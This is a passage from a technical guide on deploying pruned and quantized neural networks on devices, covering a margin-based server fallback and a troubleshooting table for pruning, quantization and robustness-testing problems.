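Falling back on a server that runs the original network suits dangers that develop more slowly, such as smoke in a warehouse. If the developer has a valid error bound ε, the device can keep the pruned network's answer whenever its margin exceeds 2ε, because the original would give the same answer. The device only has to send the remaining images to the server. If the bound is so loose that it sends nearly every image, the pruned network saves very little. The device should also raise an alarm if it loses its connection, because otherwise an attacker could disable the fallback by blocking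 the signal.

### Signs that a step has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The pruned network is no faster | The chip multiplies by the zeros | Remove whole neurons or filters |
| The number of zero weights falls after fine-tuning or quantization | Training changed the deleted weights, or the format has no zero | Hold them at zero, and choose a format that includes it |
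| One weight is many times larger than the rest | Reweighting or repair enlarged it | Check the rounding step, and consider restoring a deleted weight |
| Unusual inputs all give the same highest score | The format clips the activations | Calculate their range from the weights |
| Overall accuracy holds, but one class or group does much worse | The calibration or fine-tuning data lacked similar examples | Add examples and prune again |
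| The 8-bit file looks much more robust than the full-precision network | Rounding has defeated the attack | Attack a converted copy and run the results on the device |
| An attack with many steps does less damage than one with a single step | The attack is poorly tuned, or its substitute network is too different | Adjust the attack, or use the real weights |
| The device and the desktop disagree on the same file and input | The image processing or the arithmetic differs | Compare the values entering the first layer, then those after each layer |
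| The device accepts inputs beyond β | The range check comes too early or is missing | Move it to just before the first layer |
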